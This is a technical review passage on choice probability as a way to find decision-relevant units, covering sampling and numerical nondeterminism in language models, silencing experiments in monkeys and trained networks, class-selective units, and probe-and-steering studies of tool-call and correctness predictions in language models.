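A forward pass is one run of a network's calculations from input to output. In a standard network it contains no random step. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that repeating the same large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, 1,000 times on a graphics chip produces the same result to the last bit. Many image networks are equally predictable. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) compared four networks that classify images over several processing steps. At a fixed speed setting, three of them always gave the same answer to the same image.

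If the answer never varies, CP is undefined. A language model's answer usually does vary, because the software picks it at random according to the model's probabilities. But every unit involved in computing those probabilities has the same activity on every trial. Any trial with one answer therefore ties with any trial with the other, so each of these units has a CP of exactly 0.5.

This applies even to a unit that fully controls the probabilities. Suppose the difference between the logits of A and B equals one unit's activity, which is 1 for a particular prompt. The model then chooses A on 73% of trials. Raising the unit's activity to 3 would increase this to 95%, yet the unit's CP is 0.5 however many trials are collected.

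### Sampling adds noise after the last unit

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) separates a language model into a deterministic calculation of the logits and a random choice between the options. The random choice works as if the software added an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) to each logit and picked the option with the highest total. This procedure picks each option with exactly the probability the model gives it.

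A setting called the temperature, $T$, multiplies this noise. For two options, only the difference between the two random numbers matters. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails and has a standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.81$. The model therefore chooses A when

$$(z_A - z_B) + T\varepsilon > 0$$

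where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the logits and $\varepsilon$ is the logistic noise. Sampling at temperature $T$ thus adds noise with a standard deviation of about $1.81T$ to the decision variable. Some programs instead draw one random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if it is below A's probability, which for two options amounts to the same thing.

Sampling noise matters even when the units do vary. Suppose irrelevant details of the input change from trial to trial, as in the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, and the logit difference is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that one unit's activity has a correlation of 0.5 with that difference.

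| Temperature | Standard deviation of the sampling noise | The unit's CP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 0.57 |

The unit has the same role in the network in every row. An experimenter can avoid the loss by recording the option with the higher logit instead of the one the software picked.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a way to record the sampling noise, change the prompt and replay the same noise with the new logits. The same method would work for a change to a unit. If the answer changes when the noise is the same, the change to the unit must have caused it. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, however, different ways of drawing the random numbers can produce the same probabilities but different answers on replay, so the result for a single trial depends on how the numbers are drawn.

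### The chosen word becomes an input

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is added to the input for the next. A transformer calculates each unit's activity separately at every position in the text, so the same unit can have a CP of 0.5 before the answer and a CP of 1 just after it.

Suppose the model answers "left" or "right", and a first-layer unit has an activity of 0.31 when the model reads "left" and 0.30 when it reads "right". Every "left" trial has higher activity than every "right" trial, so with "left" as choice A, the unit's CP is 1, even though it had no influence on the choice. The size of the difference doesn't matter because CP depends only on rank order, so any unit that responds even slightly differently to the two words will have a CP of 0 or 1 at this position.

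This resembles feedback in a brain, except that no noise obscures it. Averaging a unit's activity over the whole text doesn't help, because the earlier positions contribute the same amount on every trial, so the average still separates the two choices perfectly. The experimenter should use only activity up to the position where the model calculates the logits for its answer.

The cut-off is less clear when the model writes out its reasoning first, because words sampled early in the reasoning can influence the final answer and so cause real variation in the decision. Suppose the model starts its reasoning with "since" on half the trials and "although" on the other half, and chooses A on 90% of the "since" trials and 10% of the "although" trials. Any later unit that perfectly distinguishes the two words has a CP of 0.90. Some of these units may carry the word's effect to the answer, while others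 only encode which word was sampled.

### Small numerical differences between runs

Commercial language models can give different answers to the same request even with the temperature at 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. The underlying cause is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

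Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the logits. Rerunning the same batch would give identical results, but a user can't control which batch a request joins.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab changed the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

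Such differences matter most when two options are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) ran test questions 50 times each alongside varying sets of other questions. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities changed noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. With two options, a small change $\delta$ in the logit difference changes A's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is $0.25\delta$ at 0.5 but only $0.01\delta$ at 0.99.

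Small differences can add up over a long answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature 0 with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these combinations when it used a common 16-bit number format. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

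Rounding differences are a poor basis for CP. Suppose the server alternates between two batch sizes, and a model with two nearly tied options answers A at one size and B at the other. Each unit has one activity value per batch size. If those values differ even in the last digit, the unit's CP is 0 or 1, whether or not the unit affects the answer. More batch sizes would make the CP values less extreme, but each change in batch size would still affect many units at once, creating shared noise.

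The split between choices may also be very uneven. With 992 trials of one choice and 8 of the other, the standard error of CP is about 0.10. At a temperature of 1, the problem is instead that sampling noise is usually far larger than the rounding differences. If rounding gives the logit difference a standard deviation of 0.05, even a unit perfectly correlated with this difference has a CP of only about 0.51.

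*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that runs can differ even when requests are sent one at a time. Servers often save calculations for the start of a prompt they have already processed, and reusing them changes how many tokens the next forward pass has to compute. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a random seed, the number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable, fixes only the sampling, and that removing numerical differences requires calculations that don't depend on the batch.

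LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials of a test with varying batches, and only one in every test after switching to a deterministic mode. The mode made the system about 34% slower on average. It also makes repeated trials give exactly the same result, so any variation has to come from a known source, such as noise the experimenter adds to the units.

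### Networks with noise built in

Some networks have random variation in their units by design. Dropout, a common training method, randomly switches off units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Designers normally turn this noise off after training, but McClure, Kietzmann and colleagues kept a similar kind of noise on in *Modelling Human Visual Uncertainty using Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their network recognized objects from 565 categories, and each unit's input varied randomly in proportion to the input's size. Accuracy was 49.1% without noise, 53.4% with noise during training only, and 55.1% with noise during both training and testing.

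In such a network, the noise in the first layer is independent from unit to unit, which is the favourable case described earlier, where bystanders have a CP of 0.5. Later layers combine the first layer's noise with their own, so their units share noise. Each decision in this network was also based on an average of ten noisy passes over the image. A unit's activity on one pass would have a correlation with the final decision variable about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times smaller than the correlation for its activity averaged over all ten.

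In RTNet, a network built by Rafiei and colleagues, variability comes from random connection weights. The network processes each image several times, each time drawing all its weights afresh from a distribution learned in training. It adds up the evidence for each possible answer until one reaches a threshold. On a task of recognizing handwritten digits from 1 to 8 in noisy images, RTNet changed its answer on 20% of repeated images, compared with 36% for the 60 people tested. Both changed their answers more often when the images were harder or when they had to respond faster.

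RTNet's units vary between trials, so an experimenter could calculate CP for a pair of answers, such as 3 and 8. Interpreting it would be harder than with noise in the units:

- Five of the eight layers are convolutional, which means they apply the same set of weights at every position in the image. One random change in a weight therefore affects many units together, which creates shared noise.
- Noise in the weights after a unit changes the decision without changing the unit's activity. If only the final weights were noisy, every unit would have a CP of 0.5, as with sampling.
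- The number of looks varies from trial to trial. If "8" answers usually take longer, a unit's total activity will tend to be higher before them, even if its activity on each look is unrelated to the answer. Averaging over looks instead of summing avoids this.

Recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks often include noise. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023), every unit receives independent noise at each time step and starts each trial from a random state. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships in the brain* (2026) describes networks of 64 units, trained on five perceptual decision tasks, with a noise term in the equation for their activity.

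Noise added independently to each unit of a recurrent network soon spreads to other units through the connections. Suppose the decision variable equals unit A's activity, and one step later unit B receives that activity plus independent noise of equal variance. B then has a choice probability of 0.83, although it has no effect on the decision.

Experimenters should check whether the noise is still on when they record trials. The decision networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) had noise in their units during training but not during evaluation. During evaluation, such networks would produce exactly the same activity on every trial with the same input and starting state.

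The noise may also be in the input. *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* describes a network of 100 units that receives two noisy signals and has to decide which is larger. CP may then largely reflect how sensitive the units are to the evidence, as with chance motion in the dots task.

### Variation around one input and decisions across inputs

CP finds units that explain why a network makes different choices when the input is the same. These may not be the units that determine how its choices depend on the input. Suppose a network must choose A for stimulus 1 and B for stimulus 2. Unit S has an activity of exactly +1 for stimulus 1 and −1 for stimulus 2. Unit N ignores the stimulus and varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The decision variable is

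$$d = 2S + N$$

and the network chooses A when $d$ is above zero. It is correct on 97.7% of trials.

| Unit | CP | Accuracy if its activity were always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.5 | 50% |
| N | 1 | 100% |

CP gives the highest possible score to the unit whose only effect is to cause errors, and it fails to detect S, the only unit that helps the network decide correctly. Detecting S requires comparing the two stimuli, but pooling their trials would give the same high value to any unit that tracked the stimulus equally well without affecting the decision.

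Koulakov, Rinberg and Tsigankov, in *How to find decision makers in neural circuits?* (2004), deliberately define decision-making in terms of variation, with a unit's contribution equal to the variance of its own noise multiplied by the square of its effect on the output. Unit N therefore contributes 1 × 1² = 1, and unit S contributes 0 × 2² = 0. They regard a unit without noise as a relay for a decision made elsewhere, and suggest that when the input determines everything, the environment could be called the decision maker.

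This definition is reasonable for explaining why a model gave different answers to the same question, but poor for finding the part of the network that works out the answer. Koulakov and colleagues also offer a second measure, which treats all units as equally noisy and depends only on the square of each unit's effect on the output. It gives S a value of 4 and N a value of 1. Calculating it requires knowing the connections or intervening on the network.

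CP doesn't match even the first definition exactly, because it also reflects noise that a unit receives from other units. In a chain of ten units, for example, each unit might pass on the previous unit's activity plus independent noise of equal variance, with the sign of the last unit's activity giving the choice. The noise added by each unit affects the choice equally, but CP rises from 0.64 for the first unit to 1 for the last, because the last unit carries the noise of the whole chain.

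Koulakov and colleagues therefore look at how much the correlation with the choice increases from one unit to the next. In this chain, the squared choice correlation increases by 0.1 at every unit, which is each unit's share of the noise. The method works for chains and branching trees, but the researchers could not extend it to networks with loops.

The irrelevant input details that an experimenter varies determine which units CP can find. If an image's elements change position between trials, CP will pick out units whose responses to those positions vary with the decision. If the wording of a question changes instead, CP may pick out different units. Both sets of trials could count as having a fixed stimulus, so a reported CP for an artificial network means little without a description of what varied.

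### The unknown sources in brains

Neuroscientists often use the word "noise" for variation that nobody has explained. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* recommends the term "unexplained variability", because a neuron that seems noisy may be responding to something the experimenter didn't control, such as mental imagery. *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* lists physical sources of variation, such as random changes in the channels that let charged particles into neurons and in the chemical signals between neurons. But groups of neurons often vary together, which suggests that randomness within individual neurons isn't the main cause. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward stochastic neural computing*, describe two other possible explanations: activity patterns that emerge from a circuit's own connections, and uncertainty in the sensory input.

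In *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2025) measured how the stimulus, the animal's movements and the state of its brain each contribute to this variability. They analyzed the Allen Institute's public recordings from the visual cortex of 25 mice, averaging about 300 neurons per mouse, while each mouse repeatedly watched the same 30-second film. Each factor's contribution differed widely between neurons, and the most important factor could change within seconds.

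In an artificial network, an experimenter can remove the sampling noise, the rounding differences or the built-in noise separately, rerun the same trials and see which CPs change. A neuroscientist can't remove sources of variability one at a time like this. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) points out that the experimenter can also record every unit and read every connection weight in an artificial network.

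Nearly all neurons vary to some degree, so CP is unlikely to miss a decisive neuron completely, but it can still rank one too low. For example, if two neurons have independent noise, one with a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 will have a CP closer to 0.5 than one with a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, even though a given change in the first neuron's activity affects the decision four times as much.

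## What happens when the selected units are silenced?

If a unit drives a decision, switching it off should change the choices. Researchers have tried this in trained networks and in brain areas whose neurons predict choices, and switching off the best predictors has not always had the largest effect.

### The better predictor can be dispensable

Areas VIP and MSTd both respond to visual and physical cues to self-motion. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* compares recordings from 88 VIP neurons and 129 MSTd neurons in monkeys that judged whether they were heading left or right. Choice correlations were larger in VIP with either cue (p < 0.001), although neurons in the two areas were about equally sensitive to heading. An experimenter would probably conclude from these recordings alone that VIP is the more important area.

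Silencing gave the opposite result. Researchers injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, and measured how large a heading angle the monkeys needed to answer reliably. This threshold rose significantly after injections into MSTd in three monkeys, but did not change significantly with either cue after injections into VIP in two monkeys.

The VIP recordings and injections came from different animals, so differences between individual brains could have explained the mismatch. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in another monkey, injecting the drug at VIP sites where they had already found neurons with high choice correlations. They got a similar result.

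Electrical stimulation gives similar results. According to the review *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, stimulating MSTd shifts monkeys' judgments of visual heading, but stimulating VIP does not. *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans*, however, describes VIP's role as unresolved, because an earlier study found evidence that VIP does affect heading perception.

Even if silencing VIP doesn't affect accuracy, VIP may still have weight in the decision. Suppose VIP and MSTd each supply an estimate of the heading, with independent noise. The variance is 3 for VIP's estimate and 1 for MSTd's, and the monkey decides by averaging the two.

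| | Both areas active | VIP silenced | MSTd silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimate behind the choice | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |

With both areas active, the variance of the average is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, the same as for MSTd alone. VIP has half the weight, but the noise it adds cancels the benefit of its information, so silencing it leaves accuracy unchanged. VIP's estimate also has the higher choice correlation, 0.87 against 0.5 for MSTd's, because it supplies most of the noise in the average. This toy example reproduces the whole pattern of results even though VIP contributes to the decision. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' theory, which estimates each area's weight from choice correlations and the effects of silencing, also allows VIP to contribute.

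Accuracy is a crude measure here. If we could replay the same trials with the same noise, silencing VIP in this example would reverse a third of the choices when the heading is straight ahead. In an artificial network, an experimenter can replay the trials this way and count the choices that change.

### An effect that wears off

The rest of the brain may also compensate for a silenced area. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) build up activity as evidence accumulates, and many researchers think they represent the decision variable. Yet when Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced LIP, the monkeys' choices did not change, and Zhou and Freedman (2019) found only small biases.

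Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, suspected that other areas had compensated for the silenced tissue in earlier studies. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as those studies had and tracked the effect through each session. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged whether a target on the left or one on the right had appeared first. All four answered by looking left or right.

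The researchers silenced LIP in only one hemisphere. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus gave LIP neurons an artificial receptor so that the drug clozapine would inhibit them.

In the first 100 trials after silencing, every monkey chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before (p ≤ 0.02 for each monkey). Across sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were correct on about 60% of early trials when the correct target was on that side, and on 80 to 100% when it was on the other side.

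The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500, although recordings confirmed that the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next. Two monkeys took a separate test at the end of the experiment, and both still strongly preferred a treat on the same side as the silenced area. The drug was therefore still affecting their behaviour, and the compensation was specific to the decision task.

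Averaging over a whole session would have hidden much of this effect, which may help explain the earlier results. Jeurissen and colleagues also suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons. In their study, silencing mainly biased the monkeys' choices, and its effect on sensitivity to the evidence varied between animals. Because LIP in the other hemisphere was intact, the results don't show how well a monkey would decide with no LIP at all.

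Compensation can be even faster. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment by Fetsch and colleagues (2018) in which monkeys compensated for suppressed MT neurons within a single trial.

### Silencing units in recurrent networks

An experimenter can silence units in a trained network by their function rather than their location. Three sets of networks trained on decisions show how much the effect of silencing depends on how the experimenter groups the units.

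In the first, researchers trained 150 recurrent networks to report which of two noisy inputs was larger. Each network had 100 excitatory and 25 inhibitory units, and only the excitatory units fed the output directly. The researchers measured how well each unit's activity just after the stimulus predicted the choice, using the area under the ROC curve, as in CP. About 87% of inhibitory units and 72% of excitatory units did better than chance. (Pooling different stimuli could inflate these figures.)

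Extra input to the inhibitory units made the networks slower and more accurate, and more trials ended without a decision. Less input had the opposite effects. Inhibitory units therefore influence the decision even though they don't connect directly to the output. But the researchers changed the input to all the inhibitory units, whether or not a unit's activity predicted the choice, so the experiment can't show that the predictive ones matter more.

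The direction of the effect also depended on the state of the circuit. In a simplified model of the same task, extra inhibition sped up decisions when inhibition started low and slowed them when it started high. The same units could therefore appear to help or hinder a quick decision, depending on when the experimenter tested them.

Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared functional groups of units in *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*. Thirteen mice tasted mixtures of sugar and salt and licked left or right to report which taste was stronger. For each of 23 recording sessions, the researchers trained a recurrent network to do the same task and trained about 17% of its units to match the activity of neurons from that session. They then sorted all 3,681 units into groups by their activity and silenced one group at a time.

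| Group | What the activity followed | Share of units | Accuracy after silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The concentration of sugar or salt | 24.2% | Fell (p < 0.001) |
| Step-perception | Which taste was stronger, whatever the choice | 26.8% | Fell (p < 0.001) |
| Step-choice | The choice, whichever taste was stronger | 25.5% | Fell (p < 0.001) |
| Other | None of these patterns | 56.8% | No significant change (p = 0.197) |

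The shares add up to more than 100% because a unit could show different patterns at different times in the trial.

Step-choice units are the most similar to units with a high CP. Lang and colleagues identified them by comparing correct trials with errors, which separates the choice from the stimulus. Accuracy fell when these units were silenced, which suggests that at least some of them help produce the choice rather than just reflect it.

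Many of the "other" units responded to the task, with 29% reacting to the taste and 23% changing their activity before the choice. Yet the networks could still do the task when the researchers silenced all of these units at once. They were silenced together, so they can't have compensated for one another, although units outside the group might have compensated for them.

The experiment provides less evidence about how the three coding groups compare. They contain only 1,589 different units, each belonging to about 1.8 groups on average, so silencing one group also silenced many units in the others. Lang and colleagues partly addressed this by silencing units only during the first or last 1.2 seconds before the choice, selecting them by the patterns they showed in that period. Accuracy fell when they silenced linear units early or either kind of step unit late, but it did not fall significantly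 when they silenced linear units late or step units early.

Insanally, Albanna and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions of cortical neuron firing patterns, synaptic connectivity, and plasticity*, found that units with no obvious response to a task can also matter. Their networks of 1,000 spiking units had to respond to one stimulus and ignore six others. *Classically responsive* units clearly changed their average firing rate during the stimulus or the choice. The average rate of *non-classically responsive* units changed by less than 0.2 spikes per second, but the timing of their spikes carried information about the task.

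Insanally and colleagues conclude that classically responsive units contribute through their connections to the output, and less responsive units through their connections within the network. Figures from an earlier draft suggest that the less responsive units mattered more by both routes. These figures show how much d′, a measure of how well a network tells the target from the other stimuli, fell after the researchers disconnected 60 of the 600 units that feed the output. Intact networks had a d′ of about 4.6.

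| Connections removed | Loss in d′, 60 least responsive units | Loss in d′, 60 most responsive units |
|---|---|---|
| To the output | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Within the network | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the idea that output connections mainly carry signals from classically responsive units. But in both rows, disconnecting the units whose firing rate hardly changed did substantial damage. A unit with almost the same average rate before either choice will probably have a spike-count CP close to 0.5, so a search based on CP would tend to discard it.

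This does not contradict Lang and colleagues' findings. Many of their "other" units did respond to the task, and their networks used continuous firing rates, so spike timing could not carry information. Each network has to be tested to determine whether its apparently unresponsive units matter.

### The dispute over class-selective units

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers debated a similar question about networks that classify images. Some units respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as bedrooms, than to the others, so they seemed likely to be especially important.

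Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured this preference with a class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for bedrooms and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

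Class selectivity differs from CP because it compares a unit's responses to different inputs. A unit that always has an activity of 3 for bedrooms and 0 for everything else has the maximum selectivity of 1 but a CP of 0.5. The debate therefore can't settle whether CP finds important units, but it shows how the answer can change with the kind of damage researchers measure.

Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time and measured the increase in the network's error. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity barely predicted this increase (rank correlation 0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more selective units tended to matter less (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. A larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs showed no sign that selective units mattered more. The researchers suggested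 that explaining a network through its most selective units might be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed about overall accuracy but also examined each class separately. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Silencing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

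Such losses barely affect overall accuracy because it averages over so many classes. With 365 equally common classes, a drop of 23 points in one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points. When Zhou and colleagues looked at the largest loss in any single class after silencing each unit, they found larger losses for more selective units. A search for the units behind one decision should therefore test how silencing them affects that decision, since overall performance may hardly change.

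In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) objected that silencing can't show whether a network needs to develop selective units. They added a term to the training objective that penalized or rewarded selectivity. One network's average selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Another network's accuracy rose by more than 2% when its units were less selective. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

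Those results are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' results. A network can learn to recognize bedrooms without a bed unit, but if it has learned to rely on one, it may fail when that unit is silenced.

The importance of selective units also varies with depth and with the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet and silenced its units in order of selectivity. In the early and middle layers, this did less damage than silencing units in random order, but in the last group of layers it did more. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply at the start of training and then fell. Suppressing it from the start made the network learn less well, but suppressing it only from the fifth pass through the training images made little difference.

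More recent work on other networks has not found a simple rule either. In the language models that Kadir and colleagues studied, the most informative unit was usually not the most important one, but in the taste networks, the groups with clear coding patterns mattered most.

### Why silencing can mislead

Silencing changes more than the unit under test, and it can produce both false negatives and false positives.

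Redundancy can hide a unit's contribution when the unit is silenced. Suppose a decision averages 1,000 equally weighted units, every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1, and the decision is correct on 80% of trials. Fixing 900 of the units at their average activity still leaves about 79% accuracy, because most of the noise is shared. Those 900 units therefore appear almost unnecessary, even though each had the same weight as the remaining 100. Leavitt and Morcos make a similar point about image classifiers, where several units may do the same job and silencing any one of them has little effect.

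In an artificial network, the experimenter can often detect the contribution of one unit in a pool by measuring the decision variable instead of the choice. Holding the unit's activity constant shifts the decision variable slightly on almost every trial, even if hardly any choices change. This measurement misses the unit's contribution when another unit makes up for its loss. For example, if the decision variable equals the larger of two units' activities, and the two are always equal, silencing either one leaves the decision variable unchanged, while silencing both removes the signal.

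Silencing units in groups can reveal redundancy of this kind, but there are soon too many possible groups to test. Zhou and colleagues instead removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy for a particular class. Removing five units lowered accuracy for that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

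A network with fixed weights can't adapt over hundreds of trials as the monkeys did, but its later calculations may still compensate for some of the loss. For example, many networks normalize a layer's activity, rescaling it to a standard size. Suppose two units each have an activity of 1, and the network divides each activity by the square root of the sum of their squares before adding them. The result is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. If one unit is silenced, the other keeps its value of 1, so the result falls by 29% instead of the 50% expected from the weights alone.

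*Unfamiliar activity* causes the opposite error, making a unit seem more important than it is. Suppose a unit's activity has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its weight is 0.1. The decision variable has a standard deviation of 1, and the two choices are equally common. The unit's variation has almost no effect on the choices, and if its noise is independent of the other units', its CP is about 0.505. But setting the unit to zero lowers the decision variable by about 1, and the share of A choices falls from 50% to 16%. The unit supplies a constant that the network came to depend on during training, and any other source of the same constant would work equally well.

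Fixing the unit at its average activity instead of zero avoids this problem, but the average can be unusual too. A unit that is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes. This may be partly why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their averages did more damage than setting them to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Another option is to replace a unit's activity with its activity from a different trial with the same stimulus. The unit then takes only values it normally takes, but they are unrelated to the current trial. The combination of its activity with that of other units may still be abnormal, as in the earlier example where unit B has a CP of 0.5 but cancels much of unit A's noise.

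| What happens to unit B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Fixed at its average | 69% |
| Replaced with its activity from another trial | 65% |

Replacing B's activity does more harm than holding it constant, because B then adds noise of its own instead of cancelling A's. The estimated importance of a unit therefore depends on the silencing method, but either method would show that the decision relies on B.

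## What has been found about choices in language models?

Language models make choices that are easy to count, such as whether to use a tool or which of two conflicting documents to answer from. Several research groups have predicted these choices from a model's activations and then tried to change them. But no published study appears to have measured choice probability in the classical way, for single units at a fixed prompt, using only activity from before the choice. Most studies use a *direction* (a weighted combination of all the units in a layer) instead of single units, and many compare trials with different prompts.

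### Predicting a decision before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that write out their reasoning already lean towards an action before they begin. The choice was whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a search engine. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests from two datasets, When2Call and BFCL, each with a list of the available tools. They trained linear probes on the models' activations from just before the first word of reasoning.

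The probes separated requests that led to a tool call from those that didn't, with an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three. This AUROC is calculated like CP, except that it uses the probe's score instead of one unit's activity and compares trials from different prompts.

To test whether the activations influence the decision, the researchers averaged them separately for requests with and without a call and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. They added the vector to encourage calls or subtracted it to discourage them, with 100 new requests per test. The table shows how many decisions changed at the highest steering strength.

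| Model and requests | Changed from no call to call | Changed from call to no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

Steering with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the model. Some of the new decisions were not sensible. When a user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control, the Qwen model normally explained that it could not play music, but with steering it set the volume to 100.

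Before the first sampled word, the activations are the same on every repeat of a prompt, so these probes cannot predict which repeats will end in a tool call. They can only detect the model's *propensity*, meaning how likely it is to choose each option on that prompt. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but exactly 0.5 within either task.

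A probe can also succeed by detecting obvious features of the prompt, such as whether the list contains a suitable tool. *Why2Speak* (2026) checks for this by training a second classifier on the prompt text alone. Probes on the model's activations did only modestly better than this classifier before the model reasoned but much better afterward, which suggests that much of the information about the decision appeared during the reasoning.

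Propensity is still worth studying, because a researcher may be looking for a unit that makes the model call tools on the right prompts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) explicitly targets propensity by training probes to predict the model's expected success rate on each prompt. But only an intervention can show that a direction affects the propensity. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026), a probe predicted with 87% accuracy which of two kinds of response Llama 3.3 70B would give, before the model wrote anything. Adding the direction raised the rate of one kind from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

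### Comparing repeats of the same prompt

Researchers can remove differences in propensity between prompts by running each prompt many times and comparing only trials that share a prompt. The resulting AUROC is an average of the probe score's choice probabilities for each prompt, with more weight on prompts that supply more pairs of trials. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, proves that any score that depends only on the question gets exactly 0.5 on this measure.

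The studies below treat a correct and an incorrect final answer as the two choices. The values for *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) are averages over four models.

| Study and task | AUROC across questions | AUROC within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut, competition mathematics | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| He and colleagues, school mathematics | 0.68 | 0.55 |
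| He and colleagues, competition mathematics | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| He and colleagues, logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Bulut used a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, and reconstructed an earlier study's probe, which used activations from the first four tokens of reasoning. The within-question value comes from the 22 problems with enough attempts of both kinds. He and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per question and recorded activations at the end of each reasoning step.

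Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found much the same in two models that attempted 500 programming tasks ten times each. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, using activations taken after the first, third, fifth or tenth turn. The data for the second model make an AUROC of about 0.55 or more unlikely but don't rule out a weaker signal.

A unit can set the odds of a decisive word and still have a choice probability (CP) of 0.5 before the model samples that word, so CPs near 0.5 early in an attempt don't show that the early activity is unimportant.

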